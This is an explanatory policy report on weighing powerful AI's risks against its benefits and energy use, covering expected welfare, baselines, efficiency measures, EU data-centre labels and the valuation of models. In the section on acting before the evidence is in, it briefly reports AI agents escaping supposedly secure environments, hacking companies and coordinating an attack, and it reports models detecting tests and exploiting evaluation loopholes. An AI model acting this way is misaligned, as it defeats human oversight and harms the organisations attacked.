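# How Society Should Weigh the Risks of Powerful AI Models Against Their Benefits and Energy Use

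## What society is choosing between

Powerful AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI programs. They can do many kinds of skilled work and could also cause harm on a large scale. Companies decide how fast to build them and when to release them. Governments decide what to require of those companies, and towns and utilities decide whether to host and power the data centres that house the computers running the models. Each decision involves trading economic and medical benefits against some risk of disaster, losses for particular groups, and the use of electricity and other resources. Economists, philosophers and regulators developed methods for making such trade-offs in fields like road safety and climate policy, and people now apply them to AI with some difficulty.

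Developers make these models by deep learning. A program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text, images or other data well, and further training makes it useful. The best-known model families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many models now work as agents, pursuing a goal by writing files, running code and browsing the web with little supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier, but were now writing most of the software at the leading AI developers.

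### What goes into the weighing

The broadest shared account of the risks is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations and groups risks by cause: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks from wide adoption. Decision-makers need to know what is at stake and for whom, so it helps to regroup the material under benefits, catastrophic risk, distributional risk and resource use.

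The benefits of AI are already visible in healthcare, scientific research and education, though they vary widely between countries. Most of the case for continuing to develop it rests on future benefits, such as faster economic growth and cures for major diseases.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. One route to such harm is AI helping people build biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build one. Another route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think this could end in extinction,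 while others find such outcomes implausible.

Distributional risk is the chance that the gains go to some people and the losses to others. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, compared with 40% in emerging ones. These percentages measure how many jobs AI could affect, and on their own are little help in predicting who will lose work. AI may also shift income from workers to the owners of companies, and from poorer countries to richer ones.

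Resource use covers electricity, water and hardware. The 2026 edition of the Report leaves out environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered, so evidence on energy has to come from other sources. Resource use has also become a political issue. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of data centre investment in the United States. A rise in household electricity bills falls under both resource use and distribution, so anyone totalling the effects must be careful to count it only once.

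### The options

Society's realistic options are to proceed with AI, proceed with conditions, delay, restrict some uses, or stop. During 2026, each had either a real-world example or a serious advocate. Hardly any decision-maker faces a choice between AI and no AI, because close to a billion people were using these models by the end of 2025 and several companies in more than one country can build them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the question as how to build AI as well as whether to.

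The line between proceeding and proceeding with conditions is blurry because it depends on whether a voluntary promise counts as a condition. In September 2026 six AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei wants conditions with legal force: a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

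In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no incident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security around the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what people intend.

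Restrictions can limit who uses an AI model or where it is used. The US government had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, so for everyone else the restriction was a short delay. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack abilities. A government could instead keep AI out of critical systems such as energy grids, but society would then lose any benefits AI would have brought there.

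Another option is to stop development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the position of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers both stopping and pausing infeasible and undesirable. More than a dozen US states recently considered a narrower measure, moratoria on new data centres, which would halt construction locally without restricting the models themselves.

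### How the baseline changes the answer

Each option has benefits and drawbacks only relative to a baseline, which is what would happen without the decision under review. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if they choose different baselines.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a model. In this invented example, if it goes ahead, the industry as a whole produces $100 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected loss of $200 billion, so this is $100 billion worse than a world with no such models. Now suppose that rivals would build much the same models anyway, with $90 billion of benefits and a 0.98% chance of the same catastrophe, an expected loss of $196 billion. Compared with that world, the company adds $10 billion of benefits and $4 billion of expected loss,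 so going ahead is $6 billion better.

Both calculations are correct. A company that controls only its own decisions has good reason to use as its baseline a world where rivals build the models anyway. A government that can bind every company should use something closer to a world without the models. Ten companies can each correctly calculate that joining in does $6 billion of good, even though the ten together leave everyone $100 billion worse off. This happens when most of the risk comes from the first few companies to build the models and each later one adds little.

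Anthropic's founding argument depends on a baseline of this kind. Amodei claims that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed, because rivals copy its safety practices. His evidence is mostly about recruitment. When new hires tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies take more interest in that practice. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

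A six-week delay adds less than six weeks of safety, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is considering how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is considering how much it benefits everyone else. If the model is roughly right, Anthropic is accepting a large competitive setback for very little added safety.

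Lifland sees more promise in a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legally required period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

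### Five terms and their arithmetic

*Expected welfare* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together. A 99% chance of gaining 100 units and a 1% chance of losing 5,000 gives 99 − 50 = 49, which favours going ahead. If the chance of the loss rises to 3%, the sum becomes 97 − 150 = −53. A small probability can therefore change the decision when the loss is large enough. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in 2014. A writer in *Resources* has made the same argument for guardrails on AI, while admitting to not knowing how likely the disasters are.

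The *value of a statistical life* puts deaths on the same scale as money. It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation uses this $14.2 million figure for 2025. Economists often use a round $10 million, close to the department's figure for 2016. Because these figures come from choices about small risks, multiplying them by the world's population to price extinction extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

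*Discounting* gives future benefits and harms less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm of $100 counts as $100 ÷ 1.03⁵ = $86 if it comes in five years, and as about $5 if it comes in a hundred. Much of the worst climate damage is decades or centuries away, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within several years. Discounting therefore only slightly reduces the weight of the immediate harm from such a catastrophe, but it greatly reduces the weight of the centuries of human life that an extinction would cut off.

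An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. If a data centre earns its owner $10 million but costs the neighbours $12 million, the owner still builds it, even though society loses $2 million overall. Bengio and colleagues describe many AI harms in these terms. When a model helps someone create fake intimate images, the harm falls on the victims and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

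*Social choice* is the study of how to combine many people's preferences and beliefs into one collective decision. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about combining inputs such as votes, preferences, judgements and welfare, rather than a single theory. The method of combining them can determine the outcome. If three people value a policy at +5, +5 and −12, it wins a majority vote by two to one, but the values add up to −2. Someone must therefore first decide whether to count votes or add up gains and losses.

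### Acting before the evidence is in

The figures that matter most for these calculations tend to become available late for AI. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may lock in ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave society exposed while they wait for firm evidence.

Some early rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computation each time it answers, which a limit on training can miss. Waiting also has risks, as the Report itself illustrates. Its evidence stops in December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour but failed on longer ones, and it concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks,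 2026) reports that by the following summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and had hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents don't meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because people could still regain control, but they suggest that an official assessment can go out of date in well under a year.

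Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This limits how much more testing can help, since a model may get a reassuring result only because it detected the test.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Arguments about AI policy usually mix disagreements about facts and probabilities, about values, and about who should decide. Amodei's case against a pause contains all three. Whether stopping is infeasible and whether developers can build AI safely, as he claims, are questions of fact. His claim that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is largely a judgement about which outcomes are worse. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, which leaves the company to decide whether it is.

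On the facts, Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. Evidence could in principle narrow this disagreement, as well as the dispute over loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues trace to different expectations about what future systems will be capable of, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

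Evidence is much less useful for resolving disagreements about values. Two people can both put the chance of extinction at 1% and still disagree about how much that risk matters, because one counts only people alive today and the other also counts every generation that might have followed. They can agree on how many accountants will lose their jobs but disagree about whether cheaper services for everyone else make up for it.

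Both choices also raise the question of who should decide. The writer in Resources wants legislators to set the rules, and thinks that even well-intentioned executives should not decide whether to release technologies that could upend modern life. Amodei and Lifland disagree sharply about a pause, but both think government should be able to block a dangerous model's training as well as its release. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret judgement calls. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still give government this power because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

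## Cutting energy waste as the first step

Society can cut AI's energy waste before people agree on the chance of catastrophe or on who should judge it. If an operator can get the same answers for half the electricity, people have reason to want the saving whether they fear extinction from AI or dismiss the idea. The operator also has reason to want it because it pays the power bill, as do the neighbours because they share the grid. The main argument for taking this step first is that few others suit so many different values.

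Cutting waste first can also change whether a model seems worth running. Suppose a model brings $100 million of benefits a year and uses electricity that costs society $120 million. Nobody should run it at that cost. But if two-thirds of the electricity is wasted, a careful operator could reduce the cost to $40 million, and the model would be well worth running. An assessor who valued the model before looking for waste would reject it only because its operator ran it badly. It makes more sense to remove the waste that is cheap to eliminate, then ask whether the model is worth the remaining energy and carbon.

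This reasoning doesn't always hold, because saving energy can alter the output, and people may use computing differently when it becomes cheaper.

### Where the energy goes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the energy in an ordinary exchange goes into writing, because the model can read a prompt all at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, all of them at Microsoft, estimated the energy of one answer roughly like this:

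energy per answer = PUE × power of the server × (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server produces per second)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power conversion add 20% to the computers' energy use. Suppose a server draws 7 kilowatts and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. A 300-token answer takes 0.15 seconds of the server's time and uses 0.29 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.35 Wh with the building's overhead. That would run a 10-watt light bulb for about two minutes.

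Using realistic ranges for each quantity, Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per answer for models with more than 200 billion weights. Microsoft has an interest in low figures, but outside measurements are, if anything, lower. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the team estimated 0.39 Wh, while an independent benchmark measured 0.21 Wh, partly because most such measurements cover only the chips. The often-repeated figure of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT answer dates from 2023 and doesn't account for large services sharing each server among many users.

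Some models write thousands of tokens of working before they reply, and at 5,000 tokens the median energy per query rises to 3.91 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a service handling a billion ordinary queries a day needs 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) daily. That is more than a billion times the median for an ordinary query, because a few long answers raise the average and operators keep spare servers running. If a tenth of the queries become long ones, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and that tenth uses more than 60% of the electricity.

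### What each measure saves

*Sharing a server* saves the most energy in these measurements. A chip that answers one person at a time spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, but it can fetch them once for a whole batch of requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one request at a time with 64 together on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and found that batching cut energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that going from 32 to 256 simultaneous requests saved only about another 25% for a model with 70 billion weights. Large services already batch their requests, so the waste is mostly elsewhere, such as at companies that run their own models on servers with few users.

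*Quantisation* means storing a model's weights with fewer digits, for example in 8 bits each instead of 16, so that the chip moves less data. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) measured a 42.3% cut in chip energy from this change in one model with 70 billion weights. Limiting the chips' clock speed as well brought energy use 61% below the starting point, though this usually slows the answers. *TokenPowerBench* put the saving from quantisation at roughly 30%. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports larger savings, four- to eightfold on long inputs, but its baseline is 32-bit weights, which large services seldom use. Several of the 8-bit methods it tested saved little. Oviedo and colleagues assume 8-bit weights in their estimates, so a well-run service may already have made most of this saving.

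Choosing a smaller model is a simpler way to save energy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a model with 32 billion weights used 2.7 to 3.0 times as much energy per token as one with 8 billion. Energy per correct answer would be more useful to a buyer, but the study left it out because its scoring was unreliable. If the small model needs three attempts at a job that the large one gets right the first time, it no longer saves energy.

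*Distillation* narrows that gap in quality by training a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, with 671 billion weights, into a version of Llama with 70 billion. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an answer of ordinary length takes 0.63 Wh with R1 and 0.09 Wh with a Llama of that size, so the distilled model should need about a seventh of the energy. It is usually somewhat worse than the large model at hard problems, and somebody has to train the large model first.

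*Sparse models* process each token with only a few of their parts, leaving most of their weights unused at any moment. Evidence on how much energy this saves is limited. In the Microsoft estimates, Mixtral 8x22B, a sparse model, uses 0.06 Wh and the 70-billion-parameter Llama uses 0.09 Wh, even though Mixtral has about twice as many weights. But in measurements the same team collected, Mixtral used more energy than the Llama, 0.11 Wh compared with 0.04 Wh, and those measurements come from different versions of a benchmark.

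*Newer chips* do more work for each unit of energy. Oviedo and colleagues assume that Nvidia's Blackwell generation produces 2.8 times as many tokens per second as the H100. The newer chips also draw more power, so the energy per answer probably falls by roughly half. Making a chip takes energy too, so replacing a working chip early offsets part of the saving.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that measures already in use somewhere, or close to it, could together cut the energy needed for an answer by a factor of 8 to 20. For a whole service, they estimate a smaller saving of about half, from 1.7 GWh a day to 0.8 GWh. The whole-service estimate is the safer one for grid planning.

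*Moving training to a cleaner grid* cuts carbon emissions but not energy use. Developers can train a model wherever the power is cleanest because no user is waiting for a response, whereas a chatbot often has to run near its users. Suppose a training run uses 50 GWh. On a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it causes 40,000 tonnes of emissions. On a hydroelectric grid at 0.03 kilograms, it causes 1,500 tonnes. The true saving can be much smaller, because a dam can't always produce more power when demand rises. If the developer uses hydropower that a neighbouring region would have bought, and that region burns gas instead, the training run still causes emissions there.

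### Why total use keeps rising

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, reported in April 2026 that energy use per AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year, faster than for any other energy technology in history. Yet according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' electricity use rose by 17% that year, and use at AI-focused sites by about 50%, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. The agency expects data centres' use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global demand, and use at AI-focused sites to triple.

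Short text questions account for little of data centres' energy use. The IEA calculates that if AI answered every conventional internet search with simple text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Agents, video and long reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Kauf's slides for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), chart simple text on a scale up to 0.4 Wh and agents' tasks on a scale up to 60 Wh. If an agent's task takes a thousand times the energy of a text answer, moving one request in a thousand from text to an agent roughly doubles the energy used by all the requests.

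A request can use a lot of energy without wasting it. An agent that spends 60 Wh on a programming job that would have taken someone a day may be an excellent use of energy. Calling the agent a thousand times less efficient than a chatbot ignores that the two do different work. Efficiency is useful output per unit of energy, and the work that the IEA counts as a "task" can change from year to year.

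The *rebound effect* is the extra use that follows when efficiency makes a service cheaper. If energy per task falls tenfold and the number of tasks grows fifteenfold, total energy use rises by 50% (15 ÷ 10 = 1.5). In the IEA's figures for 2025, energy per task fell tenfold and energy use at AI-focused sites rose 50%, which would mean about fifteen times as much work. The main model providers reported three times as many active users, so the average user would account for about five times as much work as before. This estimate is rough because the same sites also train models.

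Nobody can tell from these totals how much of the growth came from efficiency, because that depends on how many tasks people would have run anyway, another baseline that no one can observe. The table keeps the tenfold and fifteenfold figures and changes only that assumption, with starting energy use set to 1.

| Growth in tasks without the efficiency gain | Energy without the gain | Energy with the gain | Share of the expected saving lost to rebound |
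|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 156% |
| Fourfold | 4 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Fifteenfold | 15 | 1.5 | 0% |

In the middle row, people would have run four times as many tasks even without the efficiency gain. At a tenth of the energy each, those tasks would have used 0.4, an expected saving of 3.6. Actual use was 1.5, so the saving was 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and rebound cancelled 1.1 of the expected 3.6, or 31%. In the top row, the efficiency gain raised total use. The bottom row has no rebound, since demand would have grown just as fast without the gain. People who cite the rise in total electricity use as proof that efficiency doesn't work are assuming something close to the top row. The real case is probably between the top and bottom rows, because falling costs explain some of the demand and better models explain a lot of it.

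### When efficiency needs a price or a cap

The extra tasks that rebound brings are worth something to the people who run them, so rebound is harmful only when the tasks are worth less than their full cost, including the damage to others. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents and its pollution does 5 cents of damage to other people. If an AI-made video takes one kilowatt-hour, a viewer who values it at 12 cents will buy the electricity and gain 2 cents, while society as a whole loses 3 cents. A charge of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would deter the viewer from making the video. If a better model then makes the same video with a tenth of the energy, the full cost falls to 1.5 cents, and the video is worth making with or without the charge.

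So governments should combine efficiency rules with a price on the damage from electricity use wherever bills leave out a large part of it. The price applies to every use, including those no regulator has thought of, and leaves people free to keep the uses they value most. A cap suits a limit that society must not exceed, such as a carbon budget or the capacity of a local grid. Under a binding cap, efficiency lets people get more from the same total instead of lowering it. New data centres can raise emissions where there is no cap, but in the EU, which already caps power station emissions through tradable permits, they mostly raise the price of permits.

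A cap on data centres' electricity use alone would be cruder, because it would treat a hospital's diagnostic model the same as a spam generator. Some of the work would also move to countries without a cap.

Efficiency rules alone can cut energy waste where the person who chooses the equipment does not pay for the power. The owner of a data centre may pick a cheap, inefficient cooling system because the tenants pay the electricity bill. Raising the price of power would increase the tenants' bills but give the owner little reason to choose a better system, whereas a minimum efficiency standard would require the owner to install one.

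### Cheaper computing and dangerous capabilities

The claim that efficiency is good on almost any values is hardest to defend when it comes to catastrophic risk. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model what happens when developers get more from each dollar they spend on training. In their model, how much computation a dollar buys depends on hardware, and how much performance that computation yields depends on algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

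Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation AI chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If language models followed the same trend, an equally good model would cost about $2 million three years later, and a company still spending $100 million would get the equivalent of 45 times as much computation.

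Dangerous abilities would then tend to appear first at the few companies with the largest budgets and reach smaller groups later. The leading companies can use the interval to build defences, for instance by using their stronger models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, because even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. They want governments to watch the largest developers closely, have them test for dangerous abilities, and use the warning time before those abilities spread.

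Two developments since 2023 strengthen the point. The paper's model covers the cost of training, but extra computation on each answer now improves results too, so making answers cheaper also raises what a given budget can achieve. Distillation and quantisation let people run a strong model on cheaper hardware, and nobody can withdraw a model's weights once the developer has released them.

Some of these measures carry much more of this risk than others. Moving a training run to a hydroelectric grid makes dangerous abilities almost no easier to reach. Better cooling also adds little risk unless the grid connection limits the site. If it does, cutting the PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 lets the site run 25% more servers on the same connection, using as much electricity as before. Better training algorithms carry most of the risk, so someone who takes catastrophe seriously has no reason to assume they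 have no downside.

The risks of greater efficiency don't by themselves justify governments holding it back. Companies look for better algorithms because it is profitable, and they would continue without any energy policy, so a rule about cooling or idle servers adds very little danger. A public subsidy for cheaper training would be harder to defend on those grounds. Efficiency also weakens safety rules that limit electricity or computation. A fixed limit allows a more capable model every year, so regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady.

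### What the rules require

The EU has gone furthest in making data centres disclose their efficiency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), dated 21 September, builds on a reporting duty for sites whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Operators had to file their first reports by September 2024 and then one each May, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) puts the number of sites at roughly 770 and cites an unnamed Commission official who said only half of them reported this year.

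The scheme turns those reports into grades from A to G. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, a PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A and anything above 1.9 a G. For water, the limits are 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour for an A and 1.0 for a G. The label also shows whether a site can adjust its demand to help the grid and whether it is ready to pass on its waste heat. The EU's database should produce the first labels by 15 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council had two months to object. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission plans a first review by the end of 2028.

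A label only discloses information, but binding limits may come later, since the Commission is consulting on minimum standards until 14 December 2026. According to Mereu, the proposed standards would require existing sites to reach a PUE below 1.5 by 2030. New sites would need a PUE below 1.3 in their design and below 1.4 after three years of operation. All energy would have to come from renewable sources by 2030. Mereu expects the standards to bind from the second quarter of 2027, but ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from an EU agency, gives that quarter as the date for the legislative proposal, so any obligation would come later.

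The technology industry objects that a single European scale grades a site in southern Spain the same way as one in Finland, where cold air does much of the cooling. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, a statement from the trade association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) adds that a site can improve its water grade by switching to cooling that uses more electricity. The association also says the scheme could drive investment out of the EU. The point about water is technically sound, since evaporating water removes heat using little electricity. The Commission has responded by publishing an explanation of climate and water stress alongside the labels and recommending that sites be compared within a region. This helps careful readers but doesn't change the grade. Microsoft had asked for an A for water at anything below 0.3 litres, three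 times the limit the Commission chose.

*EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026) reported in June that the Commission had put off the label amid a separate dispute over nuclear energy. The final version recognises nuclear power as well as renewables, though Peters complains that it leaves out geothermal energy and clean hydrogen. Mereu points to a larger gap, which is that a site can run on coal or gas at night and still look green if it buys enough certificates over the year. A second indicator may narrow this gap. Linklaters' analysis of the draft, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, describes a stricter measure, shown separately on the label, that requires clean power from new plants, generated at the times the site uses it.

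PUE has a deeper weakness, because it measures a building's overhead but not how efficiently the servers work. Suppose a site has 10 megawatts of servers and 2 megawatts of cooling, a PUE of 1.2. The operator installs better chips that do the same work with 6 megawatts, and cooling falls to 1.5 megawatts. Total demand drops from 12 to 7.5 megawatts, but the PUE rises to 1.25. PUE also counts the power used by idle servers as useful load. The grade doesn't reflect savings from batching, quantisation or smaller models, although these can be far larger than anything better cooling could achieve. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Even if every site cut its PUE from 1.5 to 1.2, the tripled load would need 2.4 times today's electricity.

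The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. They may estimate it from the computation used if they have no better figure. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request, but need not show it to buyers or the public. Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, reported in April that the EU was consulting on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. Without an agreed method, a developer could report only the energy used in the final training run and leave out failed experiments and daily use.

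China relies on efficiency targets for data centre buildings. A 2024 action plan from its state planning agency and other ministries called for new large data centres to reach a PUE of 1.25 by the end of 2025, or 1.2 in the national computing hubs, and for a national average below 1.5. These targets are tighter than the limits now under discussion in Brussels, but they also don't measure what the servers do with the electricity.

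### The case for more supply

Another view is that society should worry less about AI's demand for electricity and build more power stations. The IEA's projections partly support this, since data centres would cause about 2% of the world's power-sector emissions even in 2035. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and their provisional deals with developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. If their demand makes such plants cheaper, other buyers would benefit too. Restricting demand could also prevent uses of AI that save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known applications could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030.

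That last figure is a potential saving, and it depends on removing barriers such as a lack of digital skills and poor data. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The savings come to about 3% of final energy use, so the extra demand could cancel them out.

Timing is a bigger problem for the supply side. Gas turbines, transformers and grid connections all have long queues, while an operator can batch requests or switch to a smaller model this month. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It finds that, to be reliable, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. Adding supply in the short run therefore often means burning more gas. A power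 station built for AI may also stand half idle if investors lose interest in the technology, whereas an efficiency gain keeps its value.

The case for building more power supply is much stronger over ten years or more, because new power stations can also serve electric cars and heating, and efficiency alone is unlikely to offset AI's growth if it is as fast as the IEA describes. Efficiency also doesn't settle who should fairly pay for the new power lines and plants.

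A shortage of power would be a poor way to slow AI development, although some people who fear catastrophe might welcome one. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and developers with budgets that large can outbid almost anyone for electricity. A shortage would probably hurt universities, small firms and ordinary services well before it stopped the training of the most powerful models.

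## Valuing one model after its energy and carbon costs

After an operator has cut the waste that is cheap to cut, the model still uses energy and still causes emissions. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University proposed a formula for judging whether a model is worth them:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

V(M) is the value of model M to society, in dollars. S is its social benefit, C the damage from its carbon emissions, E the cost of its energy, and O the cost of its other environmental effects. A positive V(M) favours running the model. The researchers wanted developers to add up the terms over a model's whole life, because developers train a model once but people may use it for years.

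### The four terms

S is a net benefit that includes environmental gains, such as better monitoring of forests. The formula has no term for chips, buildings or staff, which usually cost far more than electricity, so an assessor must subtract those costs when calculating S.

C equals the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted multiplied by the social cost of carbon. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines that cost as the present value of the worldwide net damage from emitting one more tonne. EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) describes every estimate as partial, because data and models cover only some of the damage. The agency's best-known figure is $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, from its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023).

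E should include both the electricity bill and the costs that a large data centre can impose on people who don't pay that bill. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists higher local power prices, strain on the grid, and new infrastructure that taxpayers often fund.

O covers water, pollution from chip factories, discarded hardware, and climate damage that the social cost of carbon misses. Some of these are small per prompt. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical text prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use about 95,000 cubic metres a year. That water would be worth roughly $190,000 at $2 a cubic metre, but it could matter much more to a town that is short of it.

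An assessor can easily count the same cost twice. Where power stations pay for their emissions, as in the EU, the electricity price already includes part of C. A company's profit is calculated after electricity costs, so an assessor who counts profit in S should not subtract those costs again in E.

### What users, firms and patients gain

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of S. Economists instead estimate *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each of about 1,900 American users one payment, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who refused at each amount, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month. Multiplying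 by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the series, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

The average depends heavily on the few users who value the tools most. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the March total would be $16 billion. About 12% refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for around $60 of the $124.50 average. Their true valuations may be higher, which would make the total too low, but the question was hypothetical and people might not act as they answered. Surplus also includes benefits that society would not want to count. For example, if a fraudster values a chatbot at $500 a month, the total includes that value but not the victims' losses.

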